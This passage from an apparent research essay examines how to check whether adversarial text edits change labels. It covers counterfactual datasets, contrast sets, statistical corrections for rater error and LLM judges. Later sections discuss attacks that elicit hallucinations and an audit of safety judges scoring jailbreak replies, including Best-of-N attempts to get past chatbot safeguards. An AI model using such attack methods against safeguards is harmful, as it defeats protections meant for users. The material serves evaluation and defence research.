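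A rough version of this study may not need new labels. Someone could run a detector on the attacked reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues released, then group their participants' answers by whether the detector flagged each review, though the participants had no "neither" option. The TCAB benchmark of Asthana and colleagues could supply attacked texts for a fuller study.

### Texts that people rewrote to change the label

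The opposite approach starts with texts whose labels are known to have changed and tests whether detectors flag them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite IMDB reviews with the verdict reversed. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and 3 stars out of 10 became 8. Other workers made a review sarcastic by putting its praise in quotation marks. Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2%, which left 2,440 pairs of reviews.

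In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit test examples to make contrast sets. A contrast set is a group of texts close to an original test example, usually with different correct labels. The researchers didn't check their edits against a classifier, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because adversarial examples are supposed to change the model's prediction but not the correct label.

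In Gardner and colleagues' test, people who had not written the edits labelled the rewritten IMDB reviews about as accurately as the originals (93.9% against 94.3%). BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the rewritten reviews.

A detector meant to warn of classifier errors should leave most of these texts unflagged, since a customer could have written them and the classifier usually labels them correctly. If it flagged many more of them than of the originals, some of its success against automatic attacks might come from flagging any edited or unusual text. Nobody appears to have published results for a word-substitution detector on either collection.

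The closest available result comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who trained models to tell original texts from revised ones. BERT did so with 77.3% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. About half the reviews in each group were positive, so sentiment alone could not have revealed which reviews were revised. On balanced data, this accuracy means that BERT's detection rate exceeded its false positive rate by 2 × 0.773 − 1, or about 0.55. The total variation limit on detectors then implies that at most about 45% of the revised reviews could have been distributed exactly like the originals.

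So even when a person deliberately changes a text's verdict, the change often leaves traces. One possible reason is that editors reuse the same few kinds of edit, which *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests is common when workers make minimal edits. Words such as "bad" and "great" were among their most frequent insertions. The parts they left alone may also fit the new verdict badly. For example, a review that now condemns a film may keep some words of praise. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the passages that workers had edited and trained three simple models on what remained, the models still predicted the original verdict with 58% to 60% accuracy.

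The revisions were much harder to detect in SNLI, where the texts are pairs of short sentences. BERT's accuracy was 64.8% when workers had rewritten the first sentence and 69.7% when they had rewritten the second, while always answering "revised" would have been right 66.7% of the time. Because the data is unbalanced, accuracy may understate BERT's ability to detect revisions. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a detector is more likely to miss a changed label in a short text than in a long one.

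BERT had an advantage over a typical detector in this test because it had trained on revisions from the same project. A detector trained only on clean text or automatic attacks might flag far fewer of the rewritten reviews. FGWS would probably ignore "bad" and "great" because both are common words. Running existing detectors on the 2,440 pairs would test this with little effort.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people edited reviews to change a classifier's answer, and 42% of their successful edits lost the review's sentiment. These texts are another useful set. Unlike the rewritten reviews, they all changed the classifier's answer, and they contain no traces of an automatic search because people made the edits.

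### When the label changes and the prediction does not

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its old answer after an edit has changed the correct one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such an input an invariance adversarial example. If O(x) is the label that people give to x, the altered input x* satisfies

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

and people must still be able to assign x* to some class.

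To make such examples from MNIST digits, they took an image, found the closest image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of its raters agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the brightness range, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and the handmade edits on 88%.

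One classifier tested on these images had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within that limit could alter its correct answer. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically generated examples, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but some images had changed enough that the original label was no longer correct.

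The problem comes from measuring the distance between texts in a way that doesn't match their labels. "The food was bad" is one word away from "The food was good", while a faithful paraphrase may differ in every word. A classifier that keeps the same label for all changes up to the size of the paraphrase must also keep it when "good" becomes "bad". If its label can change when one word changes, it may also change when the new word is harmless.

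Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as the classification task. If every input were closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input perfectly, by giving it the class of the nearest example.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the trade-off in text. They used a synonym attack, which succeeds when the prediction changes, and an antonym attack, which replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds when the prediction stays the same. For example, BERT classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of another question about the main difference between the two, and its confidence rose when "sameness" replaced "difference".

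They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. A2T trains on adversarial examples, and SAFER trains on texts with random synonym swaps. Their own method, balanced adversarial training, pulls the embedding of a synonym-edited text towards the embedding of the original and pushes the embedding of an antonym-edited text away from it. The table gives attack success rates on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and on QQP, where the task is to find duplicate questions. The results for balanced adversarial training are for the version that compares both edits with the original at once.

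| Training | BERT, MultiNLI: synonym | BERT, MultiNLI: antonym | RoBERTa, MultiNLI: synonym | RoBERTa, MultiNLI: antonym | BERT, QQP: synonym | BERT, QQP: antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

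SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made every model more vulnerable to antonyms. Chen and colleagues found that, for BERT, A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks without increasing that of antonym attacks, and on duplicate questions it reduced both. These results hardly support their claim that A2T has the same drawback as SAFER. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how strongly the training pushes a model to ignore substitutions. Balanced training did much better on antonyms than the other methods, but protected less well against synonyms than SAFER.

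Nobody relabelled the antonym edits, so some of the model answers counted as successes for the attack may be correct. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls the weather "great" and proposes going out to have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the proposal implies outdoor activities. To make such cases less common, they chose sentence-pair tasks and left out classes that an antonym was unlikely to change.

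Detector benchmarks contain none of these errors, because they include only edits that changed the prediction. But defences that try to restore the original answer can create them. If an edit has turned a positive review into a negative one, a system like *TextShield* may flag the review, replace the decisive words and return "positive".

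## What relabelling cannot show, and whether language models can do it

A relabelling study records people's answers, and researchers then have to infer how many labels really changed. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.14% of the adversarial texts and 11.22% of the unedited ones. The difference of about 17 points underestimates how many labels changed, because readers also sometimes misread a text whose label has changed and give it the old one.

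### Correcting for readers' mistakes

Let π be the share of edited texts whose correct label has changed, and e the chance that a reader picks the wrong one of two labels. Readers disagree with the original label when they read a changed text correctly or an unchanged text wrongly. The share of disagreements is therefore

p = π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e, which gives π = (p − e) / (1 − 2e).

If all the disagreement on unedited texts comes from readers' mistakes, e is 0.1122 and π is 0.1692/0.7756, or about 22%. The same calculation gives 43% for BAE and 4% for TextFooler.

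This is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as raters, but the algebra is the same for people. If q₁ is the chance that a rater recognises a changed label and q₀ the chance that a rater recognises an unchanged one, then

π = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

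The correction's weak point is its assumption that people misread edited texts no more often than unedited ones. Participants found the adversarial texts less clear than the unedited ones, so they probably made more mistakes on them. If readers mislabel 20% of edited texts, the estimate falls from 22% to 14%. At 25% it falls to 6%, and at 28% to almost zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, and lists constant error rates among its assumptions.

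Researchers could instead measure the error rate on edited texts directly. A few careful readers would agree on the correct labels for a sample of these texts, and the researchers would count how often ordinary raters mislabelled them.

The correction also magnifies noise when raters are poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With an error rate of 40%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in p moves the estimate by five. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the two error rates for one set of films from only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected percentages came out below zero.

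### Small samples

Jin and colleagues' figure of 92% for TextFooler has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 points, so its 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 700 sentences.

Dyrmishi and colleagues had far more data, with 1,890 answers for each kind of text. Sampling error adds only about 3 points either way to the corrected figure of 22%, much less than the uncertainty about how often people misread edited texts. (The true margin is probably a little wider, because each person gave several answers, which are not independent.)

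The problem is worse for a detector's misses. If a detector misses 10% of attacks, a random sample of 100 attacks contains about ten misses. If four of those ten have a changed label, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Researchers therefore need to run the detector on a large pool of attacks first, then relabel enough of the misses.

### Nonsense, changed facts and split votes

Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants had to answer "positive" or "negative" even if a text made no sense. Suppose a share g of the edited texts is nonsense, and people label those at random. The survey's figures then fix only a combination of the two shares:

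π + g/2 = 0.22.

The labels would fit equally well if 22% of the texts had changed class and none were nonsense, or if none had changed class and 44% were nonsense. For BAE, the corresponding extremes are 43% and 86%.

An extra answer option would separate these cases. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to attack misinformation classifiers. Annotators compared each edited text with its original and judged whether the edit preserved the meaning, changed it or left the text making no sense. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a third annotator settled disagreements. One team had split words by inserting spaces, and annotators put many of its texts in the "no sense" category. Even with training and written definitions, the first two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.52.

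Labels can also be too coarse to reflect a changed fact, such as a date moved from 1990 to 1991 in a news item. Automatic similarity scores do not solve this problem. In the contest's fact-checking task, a program gave BeamAttack's texts an average similarity of 0.84 and another team's texts 0.78. People judged that the meaning was preserved in 7% of BeamAttack's texts and 96% of the other team's, which used look-alike characters and some word replacements.

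The remedy is to ask about the label and the meaning separately. In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022), 60 volunteers answered separate questions about meaning, sentiment and fluency. They saw each original beside the edited versions, with the changes in bold, so their sentiment answers are not blind labels. It would be better to ask for the label first and show the original only afterwards.

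Majority votes can also hide disagreement among readers. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a review positive and 40% would call it negative. A panel of five would return a positive majority 68% of the time, so two separate panels would disagree about 43% of the time. Yet each panel would report a single label. Publishing the split of votes would show which texts are ambiguous. Such disagreement also matters for the correction, since Lee and colleagues assume that people do not disagree, or that some fixed procedure has settled their disagreements.

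Some tasks also need more knowledge or care than typical online workers bring. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) cites earlier work in which online workers could not tell stories by GPT-2, an early language model, from stories by people, while English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. Almost anyone can judge whether a film review is favourable, but relabelling a medical or legal claim may take a specialist. Naturalness should be rated by the people the attacker wants to deceive, who may not be experts.

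### Labels and probability

Even perfect labels could not show that an example lies on the data manifold. A label says which class a text most probably belongs to, but it doesn't say how probable the text itself is. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(positive | x) = P(x | positive) / [P(x | positive) + P(x | negative)].

Multiplying both probabilities on the right by the same factor leaves the answer unchanged. For example, one sentence might have a probability of 19 × 10⁻⁹ among positive reviews and 1 × 10⁻⁹ among negative ones. A more unusual sentence might have probabilities of 19 × 10⁻²⁰ and 1 × 10⁻²⁰. Each has a 95% probability of being positive, and good readers would label them the same way, although the second is a hundred billion times rarer.

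Relabelling therefore gives an upper bound on the share of clean-like adversarial texts, but no lower bound above zero. If 22% of attacks changed label, the upper bound for a classifier with 95% accuracy is about 23%. The true share could still be zero, because all the label-changing texts might read oddly.

Researchers can add several kinds of evidence to the labels:

- **Naturalness ratings.** The same people can say whether each text seems altered. These answers need a baseline from unedited texts as well.
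- **Density estimates.** Perplexity can supply these. It is exp(−average log probability per token), so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Rare names raise it even in ordinary writing.
- **A trained comparison.** Researchers can train a program to tell the label-changing attacks from clean texts of the new class, much as Kaushik and colleagues did with revised and original reviews. The program's accuracy limits how many of those attacks can be distributed like the clean texts. If it does no better than chance, a stronger program might still find a difference.

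Checking that an edit preserves meaning, like checking that it preserves the label, doesn't show whether a person would plausibly write the edited text. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) edited questions about a supplied document to make language models answer wrongly. One example adds a stray "(a" to the end of an otherwise unchanged question about a planet's rotation. The meaning is the same, but few people would type the question that way. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues report perplexity separately from equivalence of meaning.

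### Language models as raters

Language models could relabel far more texts than people can. Chiang and Lee tried this in 2023 by having models rate short stories and sentences from adversarial attacks, using the same instructions and questions as the human raters, who were English teachers. They found that, overall, the better models gave higher ratings to the same kinds of text as the teachers did.

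Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Chiang and Lee measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau between the teachers and text-davinci-003, one of the stronger models, ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. A model can therefore get the average difference between two groups right and still be unreliable about any one text.

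In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check word substitutions. They gave it the original and the edited text with the changed words in double brackets, and it wrote a short analysis and scored from 1 to 5 how well the edit preserved the meaning. The prompt included one worked example, which gave a score of 1 for replacing "little enthusiasm" with "much enthusiasm". In a pilot study, they counted how many attacks still succeeded after people or GPT-4 had removed those that changed the meaning.

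| Attack | Usual success rate | After people's check | After GPT-4's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| FGA | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

A2T here means the attack used in the training method of that name. GPT-4's rates are close to the human raters', and BAE comes last in both. On individual texts, GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same score 72% of the time and were within one point of each other 99% of the time.

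The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Most of these edits score low, and raters who mostly give low scores will often be within a point of each other by chance. If two raters scored independently, each giving 50% of texts a 1, 30% a 2, 10% a 3, 5% a 4 and 5% a 5, they would be within a point of each other 73% of the time. A 2 and a 3 also count as agreement, but Zhou and colleagues often treat 3 as the lowest acceptable score, so one rater may be rejecting an edit that the other accepts. The human raters were five of the paper's authors, using the same prompt as GPT-4.

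GPT-4 also compared the meaning of the edited text with the original, which is different from relabelling. It gave the lowest score to an edit that changed "achieves its main strategic objective" to "perceives its cardinal political objective". The edit certainly changed the meaning, but it is much less clear that it turned a favourable remark into an unfavourable one.

Sharma and colleagues set a stricter test, in which two questions are equivalent only if each implies the other. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, partly for its speed and low cost. Two people applied the same rules to 150 random examples. The model agreed with them at kappas of 0.68 and 0.64, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.63.

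On this task, the model agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other. With 150 examples, each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.12 either way, so the small differences between the kappas could be due to chance. Agreement was also modest. If both answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.65 would mean that the model and a person disagreed on about one example in six.

The judge was still far stricter than a similarity score. In one test, Sharma and colleagues let an attack use any edited question whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original's. The judge rejected 75% of the apparent successes against one model and 80% against another, though the percentages imply only 12 to 15 questions per model.

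### An audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. People labelled 6,642 replies to harmful requests, most of which an attack had altered to get past the chatbot's safeguards. (One passage gives 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642.) On a balanced subset, three of the four judges matched the human labels 51%, 54% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

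Combining the judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three of the four judges mislabelled a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too.

These errors inflate the reported success of attacks, especially attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variants of a request, and is usually counted as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000, so the attack would almost certainly be counted as a success even if every reply were harmless. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

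The low accuracy is partly due to how the researchers chose the replies. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. According to the paper, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful. Suppose 90% of all replies are plain refusals, and a judge correctly labels 99% of those and 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be about 95%. The audit measured accuracy only on the harder replies, but those are also the replies that determine an attack's success rate.

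### Why the results differ

On balanced data, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the accuracies of 51% to 59% in one 2026 study correspond to kappas of 0.02 to 0.18. In the other 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues' judge reached kappas of 0.64 to 0.68.

Part of the gap must come from the task, since comparing two short questions is easier than deciding whether a long, sometimes garbled reply complies with a harmful request. Sharma and colleagues also sampled their examples at random, while the audit kept only replies that had already triggered one judge. The audit's judges were specialised classifiers, some based on older models, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a general-purpose model.

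Newer general-purpose judges have weaknesses too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four state-of-the-art judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable on all of them. In preliminary experiments, changes in formatting, wording or length made their judgements inconsistent. This matters for relabelling because an adversarial edit is a change of wording chosen for its effect on a model.

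The strongest models of late 2026 may well label edited film reviews more accurately than any judge in these studies. Researchers would still have to test them on attacked texts, because good results on ordinary reviews are weak evidence of accuracy on texts that an attack has selected. They would also need to check for memorisation. The standard film-review datasets have been public for more than a decade, so a model may give the original review's label from memory, which a human rater who has never seen the review cannot do.

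### The circularity of checking with a model

Adversarial texts exploit weaknesses in a language model, and another language model may have the same weaknesses. If it does, it will assign the same wrong label as the fooled classifier, and the attack will look like a harmless edit that changed the text's true class.

This could falsely suggest that changed labels explain a detector's misses. Suppose people would find a changed label in 20% of both the misses and the catches. A model judge identifies all of those, but also repeats the classifier's mistake on 25% of the label-preserving misses and 5% of the label-preserving catches. It would then label 40% of the misses and 24% of the catches as changed. This pattern is plausible because many detectors are built on language models, and two language models may classify the same text as normal.

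The problem grows when an attack uses the judge during its search. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4's scores and had attacks discard any edit that the small model scored below 3. On one set of film reviews, the attacks then succeeded on 52.3% of texts, but only 37.8% remained after GPT-4 checked the results. GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the successes that had passed the filter. The filter did help, since GPT-4 rejected about 70% without it. People might reject still more, because the small model learned from GPT-4 and may make the same mistakes.

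Sharma and colleagues face a similar difficulty. One of their attacks is penalised whenever a judge model rates its edited question as not equivalent to the original, and a judge of the same kind decides whether the attack counts. In one printed example from that attack, the original question asks for the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils, and the edited version asks which classification best fits "an organism that spreads through physical contact". A reader could reasonably say that these are different questions.

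*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* addresses the concern about circularity by comparing its judge with human labels and reporting the remaining errors. This is the right kind of check, but the labellers could see the judge's verdict on the form, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their answers towards it. For attacked texts, human raters should not see any model's answer, and researchers should estimate the judge's error rates separately for misses and catches.

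Checking the judge this way uses up much of the saving. Suppose 30% of a detector's misses have a changed label, and people relabel a random 150 of them. Those labels alone give a margin of about 7 points either way. If a model then labels an unlimited number of misses and researchers use the 150 human labels only to correct its errors, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives these margins:

| Model's accuracy on both kinds of text | Margin after correction |
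|---|---|
| 83% | 9 points |
| 90% | 6 points |
| 95% | 4 points |

On balanced data, a kappa of 0.65 implies an accuracy of roughly 83%. At that accuracy, the corrected model's estimate is less precise than one from the 150 human labels alone.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method that avoids this loss. It starts with the average of the human labels and adds λ times the difference between the model's rate on all the texts and its rate on the human-labelled ones. Researchers choose λ to reduce the variance, so if the model adds no information, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human average. Lee and colleagues caution that methods like this can become biased when the human-labelled texts differ from the rest. People would therefore have to label one random sample of the misses and another of the catches.
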